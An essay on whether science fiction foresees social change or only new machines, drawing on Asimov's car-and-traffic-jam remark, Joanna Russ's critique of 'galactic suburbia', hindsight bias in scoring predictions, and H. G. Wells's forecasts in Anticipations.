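# Does Science Fiction Predict Social Change or Only Better Machines?

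## What counts as a prediction, and what makes a change qualitative

Science fiction is about worlds that differ from the author's own through some invention, discovery or change of custom. Readers have long argued over whether its writers foresee changes in society or only better machines. In the usual example, someone in 1880 could have predicted the car fairly easily but would have found the traffic jam much harder to predict.

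The comparison between predicting the car and predicting the traffic jam comes from a 1953 essay by the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, which the mailing-list post *Predicting traffic jams, drive-in theaters, and the sexual revolution* excerpts. The comparison conflates two distinctions. The first is between machines and society, since engineers build cars but traffic jams happen only once enough people own them. The second is between a new kind of thing and more of the same. To someone in 1880, the car was a new kind of thing, while the jam was arguably more of the same because carriages had long blocked city streets. Yet the jam was harder to predict, if Asimov was right.

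Crossing the two distinctions gives four cells:

| | More of the same (quantitative change) | A new kind of thing (qualitative change) |
|---|---|---|
| **Machines** | a faster ship | a new kind of device, such as television |
| **Society** | a more crowded city | a new family or political order |

Quantitative change produces more, faster, cheaper or larger versions of what already exists, while qualitative change produces a kind of device, institution or way of living that did not exist before. A faster ship and a new political order differ in two ways, because the first is a quantitative change in technology and the second is a qualitative change in society. If writers predict the ship better, this comparison can't show whether that is because social change is hard to foresee or because qualitative change is.

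Three of the cells have examples from 1892, when the American Press Association, as a newspaper stunt, asked 74 prominent men and women to describe life a hundred years later. In the answers on transport that the Federal Highway Administration has reviewed, every country road has shade trees, electric carriages replace horses, and the trolley railway cures overcrowding in the cities. None of these predictions belongs in the fourth cell, but that may not mean much, since the answers reviewed were about transport. Fiction is a better place to look for examples of the fourth cell. *Pitfalls of Prophecy* (Westfahl, 2009) describes John Taine's novel *The Time Stream* (1930), in which a future society pairs people for marriage by analysing their genetic patterns.

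The boundaries between the cells are not sharp, as the price of cars shows. When a car costs as much as a yacht, a few rich people own one and the town stays as it was. Once most households can afford one, people move out past the end of the tram line, shops follow them, and before long there are suburbs where nobody can live without a car. The car has become cheaper but has hardly changed in kind. Suburbs are both a new way of living and a social consequence of the car, meaning something that people and institutions come to do because a technology is in use. A change in the top left cell has therefore produced one in the bottom right.

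This makes extrapolation more powerful than it sounds, and also riskier. To extrapolate is to describe a later time by continuing a known trend or enlarging a known thing. In *Looking Forward*, a talk, the science fiction writer Sawyer (2013) names it as the field's own word for its method. But trends stop. Westfahl points out that colour television sets became much cheaper from the 1950s to the 1970s, then stayed at around $200 for a long time. Moving pavements and domes over city centres, both common in fictional cities, are possible with existing technology, but no city will pay for them. In his best example, a line drawn through the amount of clothing that American society required people to wear in the 1930s and in the 1950s reaches zero in the 1970s. Universal public nudity would clearly have been a qualitative change, but the trend levelled off before reaching it.

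Dividing ideas into old and new kinds is also crude. The Soviet science fiction writers Genrich Altshuller and Pavel Amnuel instead used a four-level scale of novelty, from an idea that hardly differs from its prototype to one that has no prototype.

### Gernsback, Campbell and the claim to prophecy

The habit of treating these stories as forecasts owes a lot to two magazine editors. Hugo Gernsback, who sold radio gear and published radio magazines, launched *Amazing Stories* in April 1926. According to Michigan Public's *Before sci-fi was everywhere, this pioneering magazine championed 'scientifiction'* (2026), it was the first magazine to print only what people now call science fiction, and its slogan was "Extravagant Fiction Today … Cold Fact Tomorrow." In his opening editorial, *A New Sort of Magazine* (1926), Gernsback called Edgar Allan Poe, Jules Verne, H. G. Wells and Edward Bellamy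 "real prophets" and claimed that Verne had predicted the modern submarine "almost down to the last bolt". This praise was also advertising, because Gernsback had just secured exclusive arrangements with the holders of Verne's copyrights.

Gernsback did notice social change, and wrote in the same editorial that "our entire mode of living has changed", but he said this to explain why writers now had so much material. The one prophecy he spelled out was of a machine. Westfahl (1992), in *The Jules Verne, H.G. Wells, and Edgar Allan Poe Type of Story*, shows that he read the older authors the same way, as people who wrote stories to propose inventions. For instance, Gernsback presented Wells's "The Crystal Egg" as a possible method of communicating with another world.

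John W. Campbell, who took over the rival magazine *Astounding* in 1937, asked his writers for more scientific plausibility and wanted society included. Ellis (2017), in *A Sampling of Science Fiction Definitions*, reprints two of his statements from 1947. In one, Campbell requires a science fiction story to make "an honest effort at prophetic extrapolation from the known". In the other, he compares the genre to a good scientific theory, which explains known phenomena and predicts undiscovered ones, and says science fiction tries to do much the same for machines and for human society. But he did not think sociology was a true science yet, so a writer could not simply work out the results of applying it and would first have to forecast what a real science of sociology would look like.

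Few of the writers made any such claim for themselves. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Prediction* calls the idea that science fiction is a literature of prediction the most widespread false belief about the genre, and adds that very few of the stories Gernsback published lived up to his editorials. Robert Heinlein, one of Campbell's leading authors, asked in a 1957 lecture whether the genre's speculations are prophecy. His answer in the published version, Heinlein (1959), in *Science Fiction*, is "No." These denials deserve some weight, but they don't settle the question, because a writer who disclaims prophecy may still turn out to be right, and he loses nothing by the disclaimer if he turns out to be wrong.

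### What makes a guess checkable

A prediction is a statement about the future that is specific enough to check. In practice, it needs a date, definite wording, and some chance of being wrong.

A prediction without a date can't be proven wrong, because it could still come true later. Gernsback's blurb for "The Crystal Egg" suggested that the device might be an everyday thing in 5,000 years, which is too far off for any of us to check.

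Wording matters because judges tend to be generous. Heinlein made a specific prediction, that "your house telephone will record messages, answer simple queries, and transmit vision". A commentator at Black Gate, a fantasy and science fiction site, counted it as correct because mobile phones and voicemail come close enough. They may, but a mobile is not a house telephone, and a stricter judge could count the prediction as wrong. The electric carriages of 1892 raise the same problem. Motor vehicles did replace horses, but hardly any of them were electric for most of the following century. A generous judge would count that as foreseeing the car. The Federal Highway Administration evidently did not, since it concluded that none of the experts predicted the future of the automobile even remotely.

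Heinlein also predicted that mankind would not destroy itself. The commentator at Black Gate marks this prediction completely correct, but notes that it was safe because nobody would be around to object if it had failed. The prediction could have been false, but nobody could ever have scored it as false, so its being scored as correct is not evidence about Heinlein's judgement.

In fiction, it can also be unclear who is making a prediction. A story depicts a world, its author may or may not assert anything about the real future, and readers may later credit the story with a prediction that neither it nor its author made. Westfahl counts George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949) as a failed prediction, because Orwell saw totalitarian governments spreading in the 1940s and predicted that they would engulf the world by 1984. The novelist James Cambias, in *Accidental Prophets and Texas Sharpshooters*,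 classes the book among the "dreadful warnings", which he thinks are the only good kind of political science fiction. If people heed a warning, what it describes is not supposed to happen. The text alone doesn't settle whether the book is a failed prediction or not a prediction at all.

Essays are much easier to assess as predictions. Arthur C. Clarke set out the idea of communications satellites in an October 1945 article for *Wireless World*, which was not a story, as The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction notes. Heinlein wrote an essay about the future on assignment for *Cosmopolitan*, which rejected it. According to the Heinlein Archive, it appeared in 1952 as "Where to?" and later that year, in condensed form, as "Life in 2000 a.d." Heinlein is speaking for himself about a stated year, so a reader can check his claims against what happened.

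At the other extreme, some apparent predictions exist only in the reader's mind. In Scientific American's *Science Fiction*, an essay on the genre's record, a writer recalls publishing a story in which a shadowy research centre releases false ideas and tracks how they spread through the internet and other media. He says he did not foresee fake news on social media, though the story seems to forecast it and appeared years before Facebook. He was parodying pop culture, and the centre spread only falsehoods because mixing in ideas of varying plausibility would have complicated its experiment. Gernsback's praise of Verne has a different flaw. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction points out that working submarines had existed since at least the eighteenth century, so Verne can hardly have predicted the submarine itself, even if he got its details right.

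### Hits without foresight

Hindsight selection means remembering the guesses that came true and forgetting the rest. Suppose, for example, that writers publish 10,000 stories, each containing five guesses about the future, and that every guess has a 1% chance of coming true by luck. Those 50,000 guesses would produce 500 hits on average, even though the writers have no foresight. If the guesses are independent, the total will almost never fall below 400. An anthologist could fill an impressive book with the hundred most striking hits and their dates, leaving out about 49,500 misses.

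Real guesses are not independent, because writers borrow from each other. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction cites a count of eighteen early stories that anticipated television, and it notes that death rays were a favorite of 1930s pulp magazines. Borrowing doesn't change the average number of hits, but it clusters them, so one lucky idea can look like eighteen independent insights.

Heinlein explained the genre's successes in much this way, with the story of a racetrack tout who always had a winner because he recommended every horse in the race, each to a different customer. Cambias prefers the Texas sharpshooter, who shoots at a barn wall and then paints the target around the holes. The tout covers every outcome beforehand, while the sharpshooter chooses his target afterwards, as Gernsback did for Verne. Cambias also lists some misses that people ignore: antigravity, faster-than-light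 travel, psychic powers and force fields.

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction estimates that there are a dozen misses for each hit, which would make the hit rate (the share of a stated set of predictions that a judge finds correct) about 8%. An essay in Scientific American estimates that misses and hits are about equal, which would make it about 50%. Neither estimate is based on a count, and the gap between them shows how little anyone can learn about the hit rate from famous examples.

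Westfahl attributes the successful predictions "solely to the law of averages", but the arithmetic doesn't prove that. It shows only that many guesses would have come true even if nobody had any foresight. Testing whether anybody did would require a full list of the guesses, including the misses, and a rough estimate of how often guesses would succeed by luck alone.

Some predictions come true because people read them. In 1948 a reader named Richard Hoen sent *Astounding* a spoof letter reviewing the November 1949 issue, complete with authors and titles. According to Silverberg (2026), in *Science Fiction Predicts the Future*, the magazine's editor, Campbell, asked five of the writers Hoen had named for matching stories and printed them in that issue. The story Hoen had ranked first never appeared, because it was supposed to be by Campbell himself, under a pseudonym, and he had given up writing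 fiction. Campbell wrote in the issue's editorial that a desirable and attainable idea "has a chance of forcing itself into reality by its very existence". Hoen's letter gave a date and exact wording, could easily have been wrong, and turned out largely right. But the prediction was self-fulfilling and involved no foresight by Hoen, who had forgotten writing it.

### Why a hit rate needs a measure of difficulty

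Even a complete and honest count of successful predictions doesn't show how hard each one was to make. Heinlein's story "Solution Unsatisfactory", written in 1940, deals with atomic weapons and their effect on history. Campbell found nine major prophecies in it and judged that seven had come true. Heinlein was unimpressed. He had read the technical reports, and Campbell and an atomic physicist at Berkeley had told him about the military possibilities of uranium-235. A world war was already under way, and scientists everywhere knew the basic physics. Heinlein compared his feat to looking out of a train window, seeing another train coming head-on along the same track, and predicting a wreck.

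The other success was the "waldo", a remote-controlled mechanical hand in a 1942 story, which laboratories later built for handling radioactive material. Heinlein traced the idea to a magazine article he had read in 1918 about a man with a muscle-wasting disease who had rigged up levers to make the most of his remaining strength. Heinlein was also a mechanical engineer who had once specialised in linkages. He may have been too modest, since plenty of other people could have read the same article and did not come up with the waldo. But he was well informed and based both guesses on facts already in print or in circulation, which makes seven out of nine less impressive.

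A hit rate should be compared with the score that an informed person of the time would have expected. Suppose two more forecasters make twenty predictions each. The first gets eighteen right, but the predictions were so safe that an informed contemporary would have expected nineteen to come true. The second gets only four right, but the same contemporary would have expected one. The second forecaster, with a hit rate of 20%, is more worth listening to than the first, who scored 90% without telling informed people anything new. With so few predictions, though, some of the second forecaster's success could still be luck.

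The same correction applies when comparing predictions about machines with predictions about society. A Scientific American essay says science fiction has been particularly bad at predicting social change. Its example is the galactic empires of 1950s stories, where the heroes still smoke and the social arrangements are those of Eisenhower's America. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says that predictions about politics and sociology have generally done slightly better than those about technology. These apparently conflicting verdicts could each be right about the stories they are based on, because neither source lists the predictions it judged or estimates how hard they were.

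## The case that science fiction foresees machines and misses society

Asimov's remark about cars and traffic comes from "Social Science Fiction", an essay in the 1953 collection *Modern science fiction, its meaning and its future*. The essay also divides the genre's plots into three kinds, summarised on TV Tropes, a fan-written wiki about storytelling. A gadget story follows how somebody comes to build an invention, how it works and what it is for. An adventure story uses the invention as a prop that gets the hero into trouble or out of it. A social story is about how the invention affects people's daily lives.

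Asimov returned to the car in a 1965 essay, "Future? Tense!", and imagined what science fiction writers of 1880 might have made of it. In his parody of an adventure story, the car thunders along like a racehorse, helps to rescue the girl and then feeds itself from a can of petrol. In another story, "Crunch!", a man spends all day looking for somewhere to park. Asimov thought the parking problem was the important prediction, just as the nuclear stalemate mattered more than the bomb. He thought Heinlein had foreseen that stalemate in the story "Solution Unsatisfactory", so he believed that consequences are hard to predict but not impossible.

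Heinlein was more sweeping in "Pandora's Box." *Predicting traffic jams, drive-in theaters, and the sexual revolution* quotes his claim that, although many people had foreseen the success of the horseless carriage, he knew of "no writer, fiction or non-fiction" who foresaw what it would do to American courtship. In his view the car changed the country's sexual habits, and contraceptives "merely confirmed" the change. Heinlein had expanded and updated the essay that *Cosmopolitan* rejected into "Pandora's Box" for a collection, *The Worlds of Robert A. Heinlein*, which came out in 1966 (the Heinlein Archive gives 1965). By then he was looking back on some forty years of mass car ownership. It is also hard to establish that nobody foresaw something, and Heinlein was careful to claim only that he knew of no one who had.

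Later versions of Asimov's remark changed its meaning. Asimov had written of a traffic "problem" and said only that it was hard to predict. In 1968 the writer Frederik Pohl credited an unnamed "somebody" with saying that a good story ought to foresee the traffic jam rather than the car. Pohl often gets the credit for the remark himself. The New World's *Predicting the traffic jam, not the automobile* identifies the "somebody" as Asimov, which is probably correct.

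The editor Gardner Dozois added a further step in his 1972 anthology *A Day in the Life*. He wrote that most science fiction can predict the car and some can predict the drive-in cinema, but hardly any can predict how the drive-in will change teenagers' sexual behaviour. He traced a similar sequence from the atomic bomb to the atomic submarine, then the Strategic Air Command (which ran America's bombers and long-range missiles), and finally the McCarthy trials. In 2014 the novelist Cory Doctorow recalled the remark as saying that the writer's job was to anticipate the drive-in and then predict the sexual revolution, which is more than Dozois had claimed. Dozois's version has an advantage over Asimov's because it treats foresight as a matter of degree.

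### Joanna Russ and the suburb in space

The strongest evidence for this view comes from the novelist and critic Joanna Russ. In *The Image of Women in Science Fiction*, Russ (1970) noted that most science fiction is set far in the future, sometimes hundreds of thousands of years away. By then, she wrote, one would expect family life, personal relations and child-bearing to "have altered beyond recognition". Yet she observed that most of the stories either kept the values of her own day or went back to an idealised past (extracts in Library of America's *From The Future Is Female! More Classic Science Fiction Stories by Women*, 2022).

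Russ named Arthur C. Clarke and Asimov as examples of authors who wrote "reasonably sophisticated and literate science fiction", in a passage quoted by the science fiction magazine Strange Horizons. Even they, she said, saw relations between the sexes as those of "present-day, white, middle-class suburbia". Seventeen years earlier, Asimov himself had pointed out how hard it was to foresee social consequences. Russ found the same suburb in many stories by women, which she called "galactic suburbia". In another group, which she called ladies' magazine fiction, a sweet little heroine solves an interstellar crisis by mending her slip after her big, heroic husband has failed.

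This evidence depends unusually little on hindsight, because a reader can compare the household in a story set in the year 100,000 with ordinary households of the time when it was written. Russ complained that writers had made no guess at all about the family, not that they had guessed wrongly. By 1970 many stories did show women working competently alongside men, but she dismissed this as "a reflection of present reality, not genuine speculation". The women in those stories were either young and childless or middle-aged with grown children, and as far as she knew no story ever described how people brought up children.

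Russ's complaint is narrower than the claim that science fiction misses society. Library of America notes that she credited the genre with exploring new political organisations and economic systems. Its main omission was domestic life. A story that combines a galactic federation with 1950s marriages, for example, imagines political change but not the domestic change Russ was looking for.

Other critics agreed with Russ about the home. Ten years before her, and without her feminist purpose, the novelist Kingsley Amis had concluded that science fiction writers were evidently satisfied with "the sexual status quo". The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Feminism* quotes him and lists only a few exceptions among the men, such as Philip Wylie's *The Disappearance* (1951) and Theodore Sturgeon's *Venus Plus X* (1960). Most of the other men who imagined an alternative to male rule meant to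 show how nasty life would be under it. Russ noticed that such writers tended to associate matriarchy with bees and ants.

Another, earlier exception is George Allan England's 1916 story "June 6, 2016", mentioned in Reason magazine, in which women have become the sexual aggressors and the men don't mind. England was at least guessing about courtship, at a time when cars were spreading fast, but the story would refute Heinlein only if it traced the change to the car.

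The literary scholar Lisa Yaszek has defended the women writers whom Russ dismissed. Yaszek argues that a story can contain a conventional household without approving of it, and that stories like Judith Merril's "That Only a Mother" (1948) examine how science and technology affect women and families. The reviewer in Strange Horizons found her readings persuasive but noted that she discussed perhaps eighteen of the almost 300 women she had counted writing in the period. If Yaszek is right, these women were writing about the kind of social consequences that Asimov wanted. Russ's point still holds, though, because the family that suffers those consequences is usually the family of 1950.

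### Why consequences might be harder to foresee

An engineer can often tell from known physics whether a device will work. Its effect on society depends on the choices of millions of people who have never seen one, and some will find uses its makers never planned. io9's *You can't speculate about technology without speculating about society* gives the smartphone as an example. Someone imagining it twenty years earlier would probably not have thought of sexting, or of teenagers using phone cameras to bully each other. People also adopt a device at different speeds and in different ways, depending on their age, their income and whether they live in a city.

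But choices are sometimes easier to predict for a group than for one person. Nobody in 1880 could have said which clerk would move out of town, but it was already clear from the railways that many clerks would if the fare was low enough. A team led by the information scientist Iyad Rahwan at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin has proposed studying choices in advance, through behavioural experiments that show people simulations of near-future technologies and record what they do. According to The New World, which describes the proposal, such data could have helped governments judge how people would respond to a pandemic lockdown.

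People's choices also determine whether machines are adopted. Westfahl, Wong and Chan's *Science Fiction and the Prediction of the Future* (2011), which reprints *Pitfalls of Prophecy*, gives several examples. Families bought electric toothbrushes in the 1960s, but most went back to ordinary ones. Inventors have built working jet packs, but few people want to wear an engine that could badly burn their legs. Scientific American also blames the failure of several of Asimov's 1964 forecasts on a lack of will rather than of technology, and says that his desert solar power stations had to wait for economic and political obstacles to fall.

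This explanation separates what people can build from what they will commonly use, which is not the same as separating machines from society. It also suggests that the scoring may be biased. If a judge counts a machine as correctly predicted once a single one works, but counts a social change only once millions of people live that way, machines will look easier to predict even if writers are equally good at predicting both.

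Another explanation is that social consequences come from several inventions together. The drive-in, for example, needs both the car and the cinema. Ten inventions make 45 possible pairs and 120 possible sets of three, and a writer can't tell beforehand which of these will matter. Machines are combinations too, as the car combined an engine, a carriage and a portable fuel. But an engineer picks those parts on purpose, which nobody does for a social change.

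Inventions are only some of the causes of social change. io9 attributes the sexual revolution to the contraceptive pill and to a postwar change in attitudes towards religion and authority, while Heinlein gave most of the credit to the car. If people still disagree about the cause decades later, it seems unfair to expect a writer in 1880 to have predicted the sexual revolution from the car alone.

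Science fiction readers coped with telepaths and faster-than-light travel, and they could cope with a strange household too. This weakens the defense that writers foresaw social change but left it out because readers need a familiar society to follow the plot. The io9 essay does describe cutting futuristic touches from a story, including genetically engineered kraken sushi, partly because they were distracting. But Russ's own story "When It Changed" (1972), about two married women raising children on a world without men, won a Nebula Award. Mary Bradley Lane's *Mizora*, about an all-female society, began as a newspaper serial in Cincinnati in November 1880, the year in which Asimov placed his imaginary forecaster.

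If this explanation holds for some writers, their stories are poor evidence of what they could foresee. A novelist who expects marriage to change may still write it unchanged because she already has to explain a spaceship. But essays have no plot to protect, and Heinlein said he had found no warning about courtship in non-fiction either.

Russ thought that writers had accepted their own culture's conditioning without noticing it. If she was right, writers should be least likely to imagine changes to the customs they most take for granted, and the people hurt by those customs should be the most likely to imagine such changes. Both seem to be true. Writers invented new governments more readily than new families, and several of the early exceptions, including Charlotte Perkins Gilman's *Herland* (1915) and "Sultana's Dream" (1905) by the Bengali writer Rokheya Shekhawat Hossein, were by women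 who wanted reform.

The fit isn't perfect, since Wylie, Sturgeon and England were men. A writer can also notice a custom and still imagine its end without sympathy. In David H. Keller's "The Feminine Metamorphosis" (1929), a secret agent foils a group of women who have used hormones to pass as men and take over the world. Still, this explanation accounts for Russ's evidence better than the others do. It explains Asimov's example much less well, because everyone who lived in a large city in 1880 had noticed the traffic.

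### The car, step by step from 1880

The car itself was a reasonable guess. Steam carriages had carried passengers on British roads in the 1830s, and Nikolaus Otto's four-stroke engine was four years old. Otto's engine was heavy and ran on coal gas, so it was used as a stationary engine in workshops. A well-informed person could have seen that a lighter engine running on liquid fuel might drive a carriage, and Karl Benz patented such a vehicle in 1886.

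Mass car ownership was harder to predict. In 1880 a private carriage was a luxury, and a mechanical one looked likely to cost even more. Yet factories were already making hundreds of thousands of sewing machines a year, and selling these complicated devices to ordinary households on instalments. Someone who reasoned from this example could have imagined a cheap car. But they would also have had to expect somebody to pay for better roads, since most roads outside the towns were bad.

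Even a forecaster who foresaw mass car ownership could reasonably have expected it to ease traffic, because a car takes up less of the street than a horse and carriage and gets out of the way faster. The 1892 prediction about the trolley and overcrowding rested on the same kind of optimism. To predict the traffic problem, the forecaster also had to realize that people travel more when travel becomes easier. Predicting the parking problem required noticing that an owner who drives himself has to leave the car somewhere, whereas a rich man's coachman could take the carriage away and come back for him.

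The suburb was probably easier to foresee than the traffic jam. Railways and horse trams had already created suburbs by 1880, so a forecaster only had to imagine houses filling the gaps between the stations. H. G. Wells foresaw much of this in 1901, before most people had ridden in a car.

Shopping was different because the visible trends were misleading. Department stores were drawing customers into city centres, and Montgomery Ward had been selling to farmers by post since 1872. Out-of-town supermarkets depended on two earlier changes: the growth of suburbs where people owned cars, and the spread of refrigerators that could keep a week's food fresh.

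Any parent in 1880 could have known that courting couples wanted privacy. Respectable young men called on young women at home, with the family close by, and rural couples already took buggy rides to be alone. A novelist could easily have written a scene in which two lovers escape in a motor carriage. Predicting that cars would change courtship across a whole country is a much larger claim, because it assumes cheap cars, parents who lend them, and young people who act differently once they are out of sight.

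Suppose a well-informed person in 1880 thought there was a 70% chance of a practical car. Given the car, they thought there was a 70% chance that most families would own one, then a 70% chance that young people would be allowed to take it out alone, and then a 70% chance that courtship would change as a result. Each step is more likely than not given the one before, but the chance of all four is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. The forecaster should therefore bet on the car but against the change in courtship.

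The same reasoning applies to machines. A watchmaker in 1880 could have built a parking meter, which is a coin slot attached to a clock, but nobody would have predicted one without first predicting streets full of parked cars. The parking meter was therefore harder to foresee than the suburb, even though the suburb is a way of living rather than a machine. This suggests that the number of steps from the original invention matters at least as much as whether the result is mechanical or social. Dozois's examples fit this better than Asimov's, since the drive-in is a business one step removed from the car and teenage behaviour is a step further.

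Writers who were closer in time to a change did not always predict it better. In "The Revolt of the Pedestrians," published in 1928, when American streets were already full of cars, Keller imagined a ruling class that had driven everywhere for so long that it could no longer walk. In fact, people kept walking, and many took up running for pleasure. Westfahl uses the story to illustrate what he calls the fallacy of replacement, the assumption that a new method will drive out all the old ones.

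The network of giant moving roads in Heinlein's "The Roads Must Roll" was never built, but the story got part of the social consequence right. Long, thin cities grow up beside the roads and restaurants serve the travellers, and Reactor, an online science fiction magazine, compares these to the suburbs and chain diners that later lined American highways. Heinlein was writing around 1940, though, when businesses already lined many American roads, so this was much easier to foresee than it would have been in 1880.

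### A complaint and a standard

Pohl's version describes what a good story *should* do, and Asimov's parking example can also be read as advice to writers about where to look. Heinlein gave similar advice in his 1957 lecture. He endorsed the critic Reginald Bretnor's definition, in which the science fiction author considers the possible effects of science on human beings, and added that such an author "need not write a gadget story". In *New Worlds, New Words*, Annas (1978) called the genre potentially revolutionary but with a long history of not living up to its potential.

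Enough stories that correctly foresaw social change would refute the complaint that science fiction misses it. The same stories would only be examples of the standard that science fiction should foresee social change, which can be a good standard even if most writers fail to meet it.

A story can also meet the standard and be a bad prediction. In Pohl's own "The Midas Plague" (1954), machines produce so much that citizens must spend most of their waking hours consuming it, eating food they don't want and wearing out new clothes. Westfahl considers the story a notorious example of future stupidity because the characters take so long to think of making the robots do the consuming. By Asimov's classification it is plainly a social story, since it is about what automation does to daily life, but it was wrong about what people would do with plenty.

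## The case that science fiction foresees social change

The opposite view starts from a claim in *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* that predictions about politics and sociology had a "slightly higher success rate" than those about technology. The entry gives no count to support this, and its political examples are weak. The main one is Robert Louis Stevenson's *Strange Case of Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde* (1886), which resembles Freud's later theory of the id and so anticipates an idea in psychology rather than a change in society.

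Some of the entry's other examples count against the remark. Several stories predicted a war between Britain and Germany before 1914, but most of them centred on an invasion across the Channel that never came. According to the entry, writers got the sociology of space flight as badly wrong as the technology. In Heinlein's early stories, private businesses built most of the Moon rockets. Only William Tenn, in a 1946 story, gave the job to giant government institutions.

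Better evidence comes from H. G. Wells, although his most successful predictions are in *Anticipations* (1902, first published in 1901), a book of essays about the coming century, rather than in his fiction. Wells was already famous for *The Time Machine* and *The War of the Worlds*, but he deliberately avoided storytelling in this book. He wrote in a footnote that fiction has to be concrete and "permits of no open alternatives", so an author can't compare possible outcomes or show the reasoning behind them.

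### From travel time to the suburb

Wells bases his argument about cities on the assumption that people will spend at most two hours a day commuting. A city can therefore extend no more than an hour's travel from its centre.

| How people travel | Distance in an hour | Land within reach |
|---|---|---|
| On foot | 4 miles | about 50 square miles |
| By horse | up to 8 miles | about 200 square miles |
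| Cheap transport at 30 mph | 30 miles | about 2,800 square miles |
| Fast transport for the better-off | 100 miles | about 31,000 square miles |

The land within reach of a city's centre grows with the square of travel speed, so going from 4 mph to 30 mph gives the city about 56 times as much room. To judge how far people would spread into it, Wells weighed what draws households outward (gardens, privacy, country air for the children) against what keeps them near the centre (shops, schools, doctors, theatres). He argued that the telephone and cheap parcel delivery would give households less reason to live near shops, because they could order goods by phone and send back what they didn't want. A businessman could "sit at home in his library and bargain", and whole trades, such as publishing, could leave London. The old centre would survive as a district for walking, shopping and going out.

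Wells made this forecast only after giving up extrapolation. London's population had multiplied by about seven in the nineteenth century, and he admitted that he used to assume it would go on growing at that rate, which would have put some 45 million people in London by 2001. He had pictured them in gigantic tenements above roofed streets with moving walkways, much like the London of his 1899 novel *When the Sleeper Wakes*. In *Anticipations* he gave up this picture because he had found the cause of the trend. Railways had brought trade into the cities long before they offered most workers a cheap journey home, so people had crowded in. He argued that once fast daily travel became cheap, the same technology would let them move out again, which was a much better forecast than the novel's.

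Wells reached his prediction of motor roads through a similar chain of steps. He assumed that somebody would soon build a light, quiet engine. Motor buses would then compete with the suburban railways, get stuck behind horses, and win the right to build private roads, which lorries and hired cars would later share. The roads would be wide, with opposing traffic kept apart and bridges at the junctions, and they might be made of good asphalt but more probably of some new substance. He imagined an Englishman of 1910 reading in a magazine that America and Germany already had thousands of miles of them. Wells got the layout and the countries right, but Germany didn't start building its motorway network in earnest until the 1930s, and governments built most such roads, not bus companies.

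He also came close to predicting the traffic jam. He wrote that every new street cut through London produces "new whirlpools of traffic" where it meets the old ones. But he expected the authorities to solve the problem by banning vans from the centre and moving the buses above or below ground.

In his chapter on cities, Wells predicted that the land from Washington to Albany would be "available" to citizens of New York and Philadelphia, meaning close enough for them to live there. That was an impressive forecast for 1901, but he often gets credit for more, for instance in The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction*, which credits him with predicting the conurbation that runs from Boston to Washington. He did not claim that the land would all be built over.

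### Crabtree's scoring

In *The Futurist* in 2007, Paul Crabtree, a retired US federal analyst, scored the predictions in Wells's *Anticipations*. According to *The Wilson Quarterly*, he found that about 80% of the book's dozens of predictions were at least partly right and 60% were "extremely accurate". These figures depend on one person's judgement, including how he divided up the book. Wells wrote a continuous argument, so a judge has to decide whether suburbs, shopping by phone and working from home are three predictions or one.

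Some of Wells's predictions could be judged either right or wrong. He forecast 40 million people for New York, spread over about 31,000 square miles, far more land than anyone now counts as metropolitan New York. The Wilson Quarterly compares his figure with the 19 million who live in the metropolitan area, which makes him wrong by a factor of two. He did considerably better on his own definition. Other predictions were too easy. He expected the dominant world language to be English, "but perhaps French", and he noted that the 1901 census already showed people starting to move outward from the big cities. An informed reader in 1901 would have got some of these right too, and Crabtree's percentages don't account for that.

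The 80% is also weaker support for social foresight than it looks. In a follow-up article in *Discovering the Future*, Crabtree (2008) described Wells's few misses as mostly social and demographic. The Wilson Quarterly calls Wells "clueless about religion and women". He expected a version of Unitarian Protestantism to prevail, and he apparently never considered that women would go out to work in nearly the same numbers as men. His argument for the suburb assumed that women's "almost instinctive demand" for a household of their own would help drive families outward. That assumption would have helped his forecast for several decades, because many suburbs did depend on a wife at home, but it left him no reason to ask what else women might want. Russ found the same blind spot in 1950s fiction. Wells did, however, predict fewer marriages and more childless couples, the kind of domestic change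 that Russ looked for.

Wells's worst social forecast was that war and industry would force every country to replace democracy and monarchy with rule by "the scientifically educated, disciplined specialist". He wrote that this change could be delayed but not defeated. He also predicted that the country that most thoroughly "educates, sterilizes, exports, or poisons" its poorest people would lead the world before 2000. Specialists did gain influence, but elected politicians still govern most rich countries, and the leading country in 2000, the United States, was a democracy. Wells wanted specialists to rule, which probably made him surer that they would than his argument warranted.

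He was just as wrong about some machines. He could not imagine a submarine "doing anything but suffocate its crew and founder at sea", but within sixteen years German submarines were threatening to starve Britain. He put flying in a footnote because, he argued, people are land animals who get sick and giddy, and he thought it improbable that aircraft would ever seriously change transport.

Yet in his chapter on war, Wells predicts that the side that wins command of the air will see everything the enemy does and bomb far behind the front, while in the losing country "everybody everywhere will be perpetually and constantly looking up". The chapter also describes a craft held up by a row of contractile balloons and armed with a steel ram. Wells therefore foresaw the effect of aircraft on civilians even though he got the aircraft wrong. This is the opposite of what science fiction's critics would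 expect, since they hold that social change is harder to foresee than new machines.

Crabtree's account of Wells's method may explain this. In a 1902 lecture, Wells relied on the fairly regular behaviour of large numbers of people, as insurance companies do when they set premiums. Commuting is regular in this way. Averages don't help predict whether a submarine crew can breathe, because that depends on a few engineers solving a particular problem.

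### Did Wells's novels do as well?

Nobody seems to have scored the novels in the same way, so the comparison rests on cases. In two of them, Wells used fiction to correct his essay *Anticipations*. In the essay he leaned towards "a sort of land ironclad" on rational grounds, but he could picture only iron tortoises with their wheels smashed by shells. Two years later he published "The Land Ironclads", which The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction credits with predicting the tank. He also took aircraft seriously in *The War in the Air* (1908), though the Wright brothers had already flown by then.

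The forecasts he tied to specific dates in his later fiction are much weaker. In "The Queer Story of Brownlow's Newspaper" (1932), a man receives a London evening paper from 1971. When that day came, the *Evening Standard* checked the story against events. Futility Closet's *A Peek Ahead* (2015) judges most of the story's predictions about world affairs to be misses. It counts the fall of the Soviet Union among the hits, though that happened twenty years after the newspaper's date.

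*The Shape of Things to Come* (1933) has a better reputation because Wells predicted the start of the Second World War to within a few months. According to the blog Raritania (2013), he also thought that the Depression was the final collapse of capitalism, that the New Deal would fail because American politicians could not run it, and that the United States would be too weak to do much in a European war. But American output was back at its 1929 level by 1936 and 20% above it by 1940. Wells was wrong about how power would shift, which was the main subject of the book.

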